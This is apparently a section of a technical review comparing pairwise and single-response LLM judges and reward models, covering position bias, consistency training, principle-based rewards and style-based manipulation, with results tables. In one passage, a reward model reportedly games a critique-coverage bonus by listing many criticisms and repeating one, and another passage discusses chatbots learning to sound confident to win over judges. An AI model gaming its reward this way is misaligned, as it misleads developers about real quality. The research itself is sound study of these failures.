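Position bias is fairly convenient to fix in the labels. A developer can run the labeller on each pair in both orders, combine the verdicts once, and train on the result as long as they like.

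### Reward models that read both responses

Position bias in a pairwise generative reward model has to be corrected on every call. The model may compare many thousands of responses during training, and whichever response is in the favoured slot gets some reward it didn't earn. Randomizing the order keeps these errors from pushing the chatbot in any particular direction, but they still make training less efficient. If new responses always go in one slot and older ones in the other, the errors consistently favour either the new responses or the older ones.

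Several teams have measured how much a reward model's accuracy depends on order:

| Reward model | Test | Accuracy in the better order | Accuracy in the worse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything-8B | JudgeBench | 77.1% | 65.1% | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Formal proofs | 85.0% | 69.7% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Formal proofs | 94.9% | 9.8% | 52.4% |
| RM-R1-7B | InfoBench | 81.8% | 69.9% | 75.9% |
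| RRM-7B | PPE-IFEval | 75.8% | 29.6% | 52.7% |

The proof results come from *FormalRewardBench* (2026), and the last two rows from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). RRM-7B looks decent with the responses in one order and terrible with them in the other, but it is barely better than chance on this test. The paper that tested it shuffles the order when collecting rewards for its own model, whose accuracy barely changed with the order.

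DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B nearly always picks the proof presented first. Scoring proofs one at a time removes that bias, but the model's accuracy was then only 13.7%. It apparently can't distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones in either format.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA add the observation in the first row to their argument against pairs. RewardAnything-8B is a generative reward model that compares responses according to a principle the user supplies. JudgeBench consists of hard pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Under its usual rule, a pairwise judge gets credit only if it picks the correct response in both orders. RewardAnything scored 62.6% by that rule.

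These three figures are enough to work out the rest, if the model always picked one of the two responses:

- It was right in both orders on 62.6% of pairs.
- It picked the first response both times on 14.5%.
- It picked the second response both times on 2.5%.
- It was wrong in both orders on 20.4%.

So there is a clear bias towards the first position. Wang and colleagues conclude that rating responses individually avoids this bias and led to their score of 81.4%, the highest on the JudgeBench leaderboard at the time. Individual rating does avoid the bias, but I doubt it led to the top score, because the strict rule accounts for only 8.5 points of the 18.8-point gap. With a random order, RewardAnything would still get only 71.1%.

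Size probably explains much of the remainder. The 81.4% comes from a model with 32 billion parameters, four times as many as RewardAnything. Wang and colleagues also trained a single-response model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 64.0%, slightly above RewardAnything under the strict rule and well below its average over the two orders. This comparison is also imperfect because RewardAnything generates reasoning before its verdict and the smaller NVIDIA model doesn't.

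### Rewarding a judge for consistency

Developers can also try to train the bias out. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges at Meta on 22,000 artificial pairs. For 17,000 of them, a language model wrote the worse response by answering a distorted version of the user's request. The other 5,000 pairs answered mathematics problems, and the worse response had the wrong answer. The researchers therefore knew which response should win without asking anyone to compare them.

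The judge reasons about a pair and names a winner. In the simplest training setup, it gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. With the consistency reward, each batch includes both orders of a pair, and the judge gets 1 only if it is correct in both. Rewarding agreement alone would be risky because a judge can pick the same wrong response in both orders.

Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a judge that sees one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. The judge scored the two responses in each pair separately and got a reward if it gave the better one the higher score. So a developer can train a single-response judge on pairs, as with Bradley–Terry models.

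The next table shows the percentage of pairs each judge got right in both orders. The figure in brackets is the percentage on which the judge changed its verdict or, for single responses, gave a tie. PPE Correctness is a larger set of pairs with known answers.

| Judge | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, pairs, one random order in training | 38.3 (36.7) | 36.6 (32.9) |
| 8B, pairs, both orders in training | 39.1 (36.8) | 42.0 (27.7) |
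| 8B, pairs, consistency reward | 43.9 (28.7) | 45.4 (26.0) |
| 8B, single responses | 53.8 (9.4) | 57.7 (8.0) |
| 70B, pairs, both orders in training | 61.2 (21.9) | 60.0 (20.6) |
| 70B, single responses | 65.0 (13.7) | 60.0 (16.6) |

The consistency reward reduced the share of verdicts on PPE Correctness that changed when the responses were swapped from 36.8% to 28.7%. It did not improve accuracy, which averaged 58.8% over the two orders without the reward and 58.3% with it. On JudgeBench, the position bias may have changed direction. The judge trained without the consistency reward scored 63.1% in the dataset's order and 51.4% in reverse, while the one trained with it scored 52.3% and 64.6%.

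The single-response judge looks far better at the smaller size, and Whitehouse and colleagues present it as an effective answer to position bias. Much of its lead comes from the scoring rule, which treats a changed verdict as a complete failure. A developer who runs a pairwise judge in one random order will get the right answer half the time on those pairs, just as a developer who breaks ties with a coin toss will. Giving half credit for both changes the picture:

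| Size and test | Pairs | Single responses |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, PPE Correctness | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| 8B, JudgeBench | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| 70B, PPE Correctness | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| 70B, JudgeBench | 70.8% | 68.3% |

The 8B figures for pairs are for the judge with the consistency reward. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs here, so differences of two or three points on it mean little. On these numbers, the two formats are about equally accurate, but the single-response judge gives a clear answer more often and doesn't need a second call with the order swapped.

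### Turning comments into principles

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA took the written comments they converted into principles from *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier dataset by largely the same team. Up to three people commented on each response, in 50 to 250 words.

The conversion works as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek V3, reads a comment and lists the principles that the commenter used. For each one it quotes the relevant words and records "yes", "no" or "partially". If a commenter writes that some code fixes the problem but lacks inline comments, one entry would be "includes inline comments: no".
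2. A program checks that the quoted words really occur in the comment, allowing for small changes. This removes 2.2% of the principles, which the model had probably made up.
3. The team drops "helpfulness", because every comment begins by saying how helpful the response is. It also drops the 13.8% marked "partially", since people disagree about what partial means.
4. A principle survives only if each of the other people who commented on the response mentioned something similar. A second model measures similarity in meaning, so "accuracy" can match "correctness".

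Most of the filtering happens in the last step. The process starts with 1.2 million principles and ends with about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging the three people's versions of the same point. These include 1,414 different principles, most often about clarity, accuracy or relevance.

Three volunteers checked 126 of the results against the original comments, and a majority agreed with the extracted principle and answer 88.9% of the time. The volunteers agreed with each other only moderately (kappa = 0.447).

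The strict filter favours points that several people notice independently. That should make the labels more reliable, but the data will miss subtle errors that only one careful reader caught. Loosening the similarity threshold increased the number of examples from 33,000 to 95,000 and lowered the JudgeBench score from 76.3% to 72.3%. Tightening it left 11,000 examples and lowered the score to 73.7%.

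### What the principles add

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), in which three to five annotators per pair chose between responses from the same collection. Both models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and read one response at a time.

The principle model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, while the Bradley–Terry model scored 78.5% and 68.9%. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small errors and ignores style. On its hard comparisons, where the worse response has the more impressive formatting, the principle model scored 80.5% and the Bradley–Terry model 64.2%. On the easy ones, the Bradley–Terry model was ahead, 89.2% to 85.5%. Asking a model about accuracy evidently stops it from relying on formatting, which is an advantage when its scores are used to train a chatbot.

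However, we can't learn much about response pairs from this comparison, because the principle model differs from the Bradley–Terry model in at least two ways. It was trained on judgments of single responses, and it is given the quality to look for. Two of the paper's ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient at a time) help separate the effects of these differences.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
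|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on choices | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes/no on single responses, "helpfulness" only | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Trained on many principles, tested only with "accuracy of information" | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Trained on many principles, tested with one chosen for each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Switching from choosing between responses to judging single responses yes or no raised scores by 1.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.5 points, or about nine of 350 pairs, on JudgeBench. Adding named principles raised them by another 3.7 and 4.9 points, so roughly two thirds to three quarters of the total improvement seems to come from the principles.

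Position bias is unlikely to have caused even the smaller gain. The Bradley–Terry model scores each response separately, and the human labels in the team's earlier dataset showed at most a slight position bias.

On JudgeBench, the whole gain from principles depends on choosing the right one for each category at test time. Using "accuracy of information" for every category gives a score of 70.9%, no better than using helpfulness alone. The chosen principles are also a little strange. For reasoning problems, the model judged whether each response showed "ethical compliance". The paper doesn't explain this choice, and if the team picked principles by trying several on the benchmark, the 76.3% score will be too high.

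RM-Bench has a related problem. In its safety category, the team used "safety compliance" for requests that a chatbot should refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" for requests that it should answer. These hints reveal much of the answer. The principle model scored 96.9% in this category with them and 92.2% without them, while the Bradley–Terry model, which had no hints, scored 91.4%. A developer could give the same hints in practice, but only if someone had already sorted the prompts into those to refuse and those to answer.

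Two other comparisons in the paper make the advantage look smaller. With 8-billion-parameter models, the principle model led by only 1.1 points on each benchmark (72.5% to 71.4%, and 64.0% to 62.9%). An existing NVIDIA reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, which leaves a gap of 2.6 points instead of 7.4.

### Training a chatbot with the principles

Wang and colleagues trained the chatbot Qwen3-32B with GRPO and tested it on Arena Hard v2. It scored 44.0% before this training, 47.5% after training with the Bradley–Terry model, and 55.6% after training with principles.

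One of these runs used a Bradley–Terry reward model, which scores a response in under a tenth of a second. The other used a generative reward model that reasons about the response and the principle before answering yes or no, which takes over ten seconds. The generative model also took 512 node-hours to train, compared with 30 for the Bradley–Terry model. So the eight-point difference could come from the principles, the reasoning, or both.

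The paper does include a run with the faster principle model, which raised the score of a different chatbot, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, from 5.7% to 11.9%. However, no Bradley–Terry run started from that chatbot. To isolate the effect of single-response feedback, the team would have to train the same chatbot twice with reasoning reward models that are both given the principle, one judging single responses and the other judging pairs.

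### What the commenters could see

The comments used in this method are each about a single response, but the annotators worked with pairs. According to *HelpSteer3*, they judged two responses to the same prompt one after the other and could review both before finalising their comments. The paper says this helped them calibrate and kept them from being too harsh about minor issues.

For the first *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA had annotators rate each response independently. For its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two responses in sequence, because an early analysis suggested that the scores would be better calibrated. If one response is much better than the other, its score should be much higher, and that is easier to get right with both in view. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 to 0.706 during that project, but the team also clarified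 the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators, so we can't say how much the pairs contributed.

Unlike Yelp reviewers, NVIDIA's annotators could use a second response to see what the first had left out. So the success of their comments doesn't show that people give equally good feedback when they see only one response. If anything, the team's experience suggests that a second response helps people judge the first.

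### Ratings and choices for the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares single ratings with choices more cleanly, because the same annotators gave both for the same responses. They first rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities. Then they chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could say that neither response was valid, but not that the two were equally good.

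The team trained several reward models from one 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench:

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Choices, ignoring their strength | 91.5% |
| Choices, weighted by their strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7% |
| Choices, reading both responses together | 90.0% |
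| Choices and written reasons, reading both responses together | 88.1% |

In the weighted version, a pair marked "much better" counts three times as much as one marked "slightly better". That nearly closes the gap with ratings, and the team concludes that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in it. Discarding the strength of a preference, as Anthropic did in 2022, loses useful information.

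The best model used both ratings and choices, and a further adjustment to its weights raised its score to 94.1%. Ratings and choices seem to contain partly different information, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

The models that read both responses together did worse than those that scored each response singly, but position bias explains little of the gap. Adding a swapped copy of each training pair, as NVIDIA later did for Nemotron 3 Nano, improved the model that writes out reasons from 86.8% to 88.1%, still about five points behind the ratings model. The team suspects that comparing two responses at once is harder to learn. The model also had fewer than 7,000 training pairs and learned by imitating people's written reasons. Later generative reward models, such as J1, learn by trial and error which reasoning leads to correct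 verdicts, so these results may not apply to them.

### Adding comments to pairs

If most of the gain comes from naming what is good or bad about a response, doing so should also help reward models that read pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this at Alibaba in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, using the same human comments from HelpSteer3.

Their complaint about pairs, which is unrelated to position, is that a pairwise verdict has only two possible values, so a model can often be right for a bad reason. In one of their examples, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model judges both factually correct and picks the first for its structure. The first is better, but the human commenter preferred it because the second contains historical errors. Ordinary training would reward the model fully for this verdict and so reinforce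 the bad reasoning.

Such cases are common. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict, its critique missed the human commenters' main points 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised reward model. (A language model did the matching, so these are estimates.)

The Alibaba team therefore changed the reward. A wrong verdict still earns 0 and a right one 1, but a right verdict also earns a bonus if the critique makes the same main points as the human comment. For pairs without human comments, a second model predicts whether the critique deserves the bonus. The team had to guard against new ways of cheating. When the bonus depended only on how many of the human's points the critique covered, the reward model learned to list as many criticisms as it could. In longer runs, it repeated one criticism over and over.

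With 7-billion-parameter models, the bonus improved results on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports average scores of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but the seven individual scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is probably closer to two points than three.

The team then trained two copies of the same chatbot, one with each reward model. To turn pairwise verdicts into scores, they used a tournament in which two losses eliminated a response. Four LLM judges compared the two chatbots on Arena Hard v2. On average, they preferred the one trained with the comment-based reward model on 52.3% of prompts and the other on 39.4%, with ties on the rest. Both reward models judged pairs of responses and differed in training only by the bonus, so this is better evidence for the value of written comments than NVIDIA's chatbot experiment, and the improvement didn't require giving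 up pairs.

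## Experiments in which one LLM judge scores singly and in pairs

Judging responses one at a time, rather than in pairs, prevents their order from affecting the judgment, but this helps only if the judge doesn't make worse mistakes instead. The judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained were about equally accurate in both formats. Experiments that give one judge the same responses in both formats suggest that each format leads to mistakes on different kinds of response.

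### Adding style to the losing response

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily irrelevant features sway a judge. They used answers to MT-Bench questions by six chatbots:

1. A judge compared two answers, either by choosing between them or by scoring each from 1 to 7.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change any facts or correct any mistakes.
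3. The judge evaluated the pair again. If the rewritten answer now won, the preference had flipped.

In one example, a chatbot had worked out that 15 people got on a bus, and the assertive version called this "indisputable". (The right answer is 38.)

A second test used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules. One prompt asked whether the Arctic is cold for most of the year, required bullet points and several capitalised words, and banned the words "yes" and "no". GPT-4 wrote a plain response and a version with an added feature, such as assertiveness. The assertive version called the Arctic "UNFORGIVING". Both responses followed all three rules and the judge had to assess only the formatting, so the right verdict was a tie.

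| Judge | Choices flipped | Scores flipped | Ties when choosing | Ties when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, about 35% of choices flipped and 9% of scores. The kind of feature made almost no difference to these averages.

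Position bias doesn't explain the result, because the judges compared every pair in both orders and Tripathi and colleagues combined the two verdicts. Swapping the order of the responses therefore won't fix this problem.

A flip isn't always a mistake, since the first verdict may have been wrong. o3-mini writes much better than some of the chatbots, so it may also have made their answers clearer, and Tripathi and colleagues report no control in which it reworded an answer without adding a feature. But both formats used the same rewritten answers, so this can't easily explain why choices flipped about four times as often as scores.

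In a third test, the judges evaluated a response that followed all three formatting rules and one that broke some of them. They usually identified the better response, whether they scored singly or in pairs. When the worse response was assertive and broke one or two rules, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, while the accuracy of single scores hardly changed.

Tripathi and colleagues also ranked the six chatbots in both formats and then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive. In the pairwise ranking, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably. The ranking from single scores changed less, but it was badly wrong even before the manipulation, because it put GPT-4, the strongest of the six, in the bottom three and below Alpaca-13B.

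### Whether coarse scores explain the stability

Single scores may be stable partly because they are too coarse to show a small bias. Suppose assertive wording adds 0.3 points to a response's score before the judge rounds it to a whole number. If the unrounded scores are spread evenly between whole numbers, the plain and assertive versions will get different final scores 30% of the time and tie otherwise. A pairwise judge with the same bias, and no other reason to prefer either version, could choose the assertive one every time.

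Tie rates of 85–93% therefore don't show that style had no effect on the scores. Under these assumptions, they would fit a bias of 0.07 to 0.15 points. (Tripathi and colleagues presumably rounded the scores before counting ties, because each score was an average weighted by the probability of each number, and such averages would rarely be identical.) The scale's maximum of 7 may also have hidden some bias, since both versions followed every rule and deserved a 7, which left the judge no higher score to give for confidence.

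But coarseness can't be the whole explanation, because the judge mostly caught the broken rules in the third test when scoring singly. Breaking one rule out of three is a fairly large fault, though, so this doesn't show that it would catch a subtle one.

### Trick responses and ordinary responses

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, provide better evidence that single scoring has a real advantage against misleading responses. They used 319 pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't follow it. The single scores were again weighted averages, but this time they weren't rounded, so ties can't explain the results. Jeong and colleagues ran the same comparison on ordinary responses from MT-Bench and the chat section of RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human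 label.

| Judge | Trick pairs, single | Trick pairs, pairwise | MT-Bench, single | MT-Bench, pairwise | RewardBench chat, single | RewardBench chat, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

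Single scoring did better on every set of trick pairs and worse on every set of ordinary ones. Its lead on the trick pairs shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to two points, or only about six pairs, for GPT-4o. Stronger judges may therefore gain much less from single scoring, though none of these judges is recent.

The MT-Bench figures overstate the advantage of pairs because the single scores were whole numbers, which often tie, and a tie counts as wrong if the human preferred one response. On RewardBench, where the scores had fractions and the labels had no ties, comparing responses was still 4 to 12 points more accurate than scoring them singly.

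A pairwise judge often describes the fault in a response and chooses that response anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts on trick pairs and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse response. In another case, the instruction asked for an example of artificial intelligence. One response described a robot vacuum cleaner, and the other listed uses in medicine, finance and elsewhere. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the list for its breadth. When it assessed only the list, it pointed out that the instruction had asked for one example.

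This suggested a compromise called PrePair, in which the judge first writes an assessment of each response by itself, then compares the two using both assessments. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on trick pairs rose from 36.1% to 54.2%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini lost about three points and GPT-3.5-Turbo gained slightly. For GPT-4o, PrePair made almost no difference on either benchmark. The method needs an extra call for each response, but a developer who compares one response with many others can reuse that response's assessment.

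### Labelling data to train a chatbot

A format that gives slightly less accurate verdicts could still produce better training data. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score responses from 0 to 9, either one at a time or two together. For responses scored together, they averaged the scores over both orders. In both conditions, they used the scores to pair better responses with worse ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on 30,000 of these pairs with DPO (direct preference optimization), a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model.

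Before this training, the chatbot averaged 34.0 out of 100 across five benchmarks. Its average rose to 41.5 when the labeller saw two responses together and to 43.5 when it saw one at a time. Single scoring also gave better results by about two points when Qwen 2.5 72B was the labeller, and by about one point with a different set of instructions.

All three results favour single scoring, which is decent evidence that it is the better way to label data, at least for this method. But the labeller never chose a winner directly, so the experiment only compares scoring responses alone with scoring them side by side. The chatbot also learned from pairs every time.

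He and colleagues suspect that reading two responses overloads the labeller. Whole-number scores may also have helped, because two responses with the same score can't form a pair, which removes many of the comparisons that the labeller is least sure about. Averaging over two orders can produce half points, which turn some ties into very close pairs, and He and colleagues found that pairs one point apart trained the chatbot less well than pairs two or three points apart. Whole-number scores also beat two finer methods, averaging five scores (by 1.9 points) and weighting by probability (by 1.4). Ties may do no harm in a training set with plenty of other pairs, though they would frustrate someone choosing between two answers.

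### Position bias within a rubric

Single-response scoring can have a position bias of its own. Many developers give the judge a rubric, which is a list of possible scores with a description of each. Choosing a score is then like answering a multiple-choice question, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether judges favour certain places in the list. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who studied non-transitive preferences.)

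The last option is usually a 5, so a judge may pick it because of its place or because the response deserves a 5. To separate these explanations, Xu and colleagues showed each response with ten versions of the rubric. Five were rotations of the usual order (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and five were rotations of the reverse order. Each score appeared in each place twice, so a judge that considered only the descriptions would pick each place 20% of the time.

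On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the summary listed last 31.4% of the time and the one listed first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. As in tests with two responses, the direction of the bias depended on the judge.

Having fewer options did not reliably reduce this bias, although Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA recommend yes/no answers. With two options, Gemma 3 27B's bias was equivalent to picking one position about 59% of the time, and it was smaller with three or five. The NVIDIA reward model may not share the problem, because it learned to answer a plain yes/no question, whereas the options in this test were scores with descriptions.

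The bias also tends to do less harm than position bias between responses. If a judge favours the last option, and that option is always a 5, it will score every response too high. Much of that error cancels out when a developer compares the scores, though it matters if a response needs a 4 to pass.

The remedy is to shuffle the options, score the response several times and average the results. This improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with scoring ten times in the normal order. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

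Xu and colleagues also found that averaging over the ten orders changed which of four responses scored highest on 15–41% of prompts. They attribute this to the order of the options, but these figures probably overstate the effect of position bias. With the normal order, the judge gives nearly the same whole number every time, so several responses will often tie for the top score, and averaging over different orders breaks these ties. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, changed its top response on 21–38% of prompts.

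When one prompt asks for scores on several qualities, such as coherence and relevance, the order of the qualities introduces a separate bias. Moving a quality up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Judging one quality per call, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids this.

### When comparing agrees better with people

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, had judges rate summaries and stories singly and also rank them by comparing pairs. (This team is separate from the Liu and colleagues who studied feedback in chat logs.) Their method, PairS, sorts the texts by splitting them into small groups, ranking each group, and merging the rankings by comparing the best remaining text from each. Its simplest version ranks 16 summaries with at most 49 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. A more thorough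 version also explores alternative rankings when the judge is unsure.

The table shows the rank correlation between the thorough version's results and human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Quality judged | GPT-3.5, scores | GPT-3.5, pairs | GPT-4 Turbo, scores | GPT-4 Turbo, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries (Newsroom) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Coherence of summaries (SummEval) | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
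| Consistency of summaries (SummEval) | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Complexity of stories (HANNA) | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The same LLM judge usually did better when it compared texts in pairs than when it scored them singly. The evidence is fairly strong because the human ratings used as the reference were also scores, so they didn't favour pairs. Tied scores don't explain the difference, since a method that uses finer, probability-weighted scores did about as well as plain scoring.

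The main exception for the GPT judges was consistency, meaning whether a summary agrees with its article. People gave 86.7% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, so most pairs had no real winner. Small models also gained little from comparing stories, and Llama 2 7B did much worse at judging complexity with pairs (0.17) than with scores (0.33). On the Newsroom summaries, however, Llama 2 7B's coherence scores were almost unrelated to people's (0.02), while its comparisons agreed with people's judgments much more (0.43).

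If a judge is too generous or too strict, an obvious remedy is to adjust its scores. Liu and colleagues adjusted them so that each score was as common in the judge's ratings as in people's. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on summaries. They conclude that the judge's standards differ from people's and that stretching or shifting its scale can't fix this.

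Pairwise comparisons still had to be corrected for position bias. In the simplest version of PairS, averaging the verdicts from both orders of each pair raised Mistral 7B's correlation for coherence on SummEval from 0.26 to 0.33.

*WebDevJudge* (2025), which tests judges on websites, also found that pairwise verdicts agreed better with people than single grades did, even when ties were excluded. Among the single grades, yes/no checklists worked better than scales with several points. These results support Wang and colleagues' choice of yes/no questions, but not their preference for single responses.

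### Ties and scores that vary between prompts

The ties that made single scores look good in Tripathi and colleagues' test become a weakness when one response really is better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values. Landesberg then tested it on 7,000 pairs in both formats:

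| Format | Ties | Accuracy, counting a tie as half right |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 59.8% | 60.5% |
| Pairwise | 3.9% | 80.6% |

When scoring responses one at a time, GPT-5 gave the same score to both responses in 3,662 pairs where the reference labels had a winner. When it compared these responses directly, it chose the labelled winner 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently detect many differences that its scores didn't show. The reference labels are quality scores that came with the dataset, and Landesberg didn't check them against people's votes, so GPT-5's rate of agreement with people may differ from 80.6%.

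Pairwise judges can also produce many ties if the developer records a tie whenever swapping the order changes the verdict. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which tests judgments of search results, found tie rates of about 24% to 45% under this rule. When a judge picked the same winner in both orders, it was right more than 85% of the time. Without an order swap or repeated calls, a developer may not notice that a verdict is unstable. Yagubyan's judges, for instance, often picked unstable winners between responses with nearly equal average scores.

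Single scores can also depend more on the prompt than on the response. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference labels was 0.47 over the whole dataset but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts. Suppose a judge gives every answer to an easy question a 90 and every answer to a hard question a 40. These scores may correlate well with quality overall, but they can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

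In Landesberg's main test, choosing the best of four responses, this judge achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would. Comparing pairs did much better in an analysis in which most prompts had only some of the possible comparisons. But in a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair and Landesberg accounted for cost, it did worse than single scoring for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5. An advantage in choosing between two responses may therefore not extend to choosing among four.

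### Choosing a format for the task

When a fixed standard exists, single scoring is usually the better choice. A teacher marking a mathematics solution, the task in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), has to decide how much credit it deserves, and knowing that it is better than another student's doesn't settle that. The prompt should include the standard. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had judges score responses from 1 to 5 and checked whether the response that people preferred got the higher score. Adding a reference answer raised the average accuracy of 11 open models from 67.8% to 73.6%, and the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from 80.0% to 81.7%. The stronger judges may have gained less because they could already work out much of what was in the reference.

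When two decent responses differ only slightly, comparing them usually reveals more than scoring each one separately, though the smallest differences remain hard to judge. In Landesberg's test, for pairs that had tied under single scoring, pairwise accuracy was 66% for the smallest differences and 94% for the largest.

Judging is hardest when the system being judged can adapt to the judge, as when a chatbot is in training or a company is trying to climb a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues' results favour single scoring here, because a chatbot that learns to sound confident would gain more from a pairwise judge. But they rewrote the answers only once, so single scoring may have weaknesses that only a chatbot searching repeatedly for what the judge rewards would find. Coarse scores are also a problem in training, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same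 score. Wang and colleagues' log-probability scores largely avoid these ties. For a developer who wants to keep pairs, PrePair is a reasonable option with weaker judges, though someone would need to train chatbots against both formats to find out how reliable each one stays.
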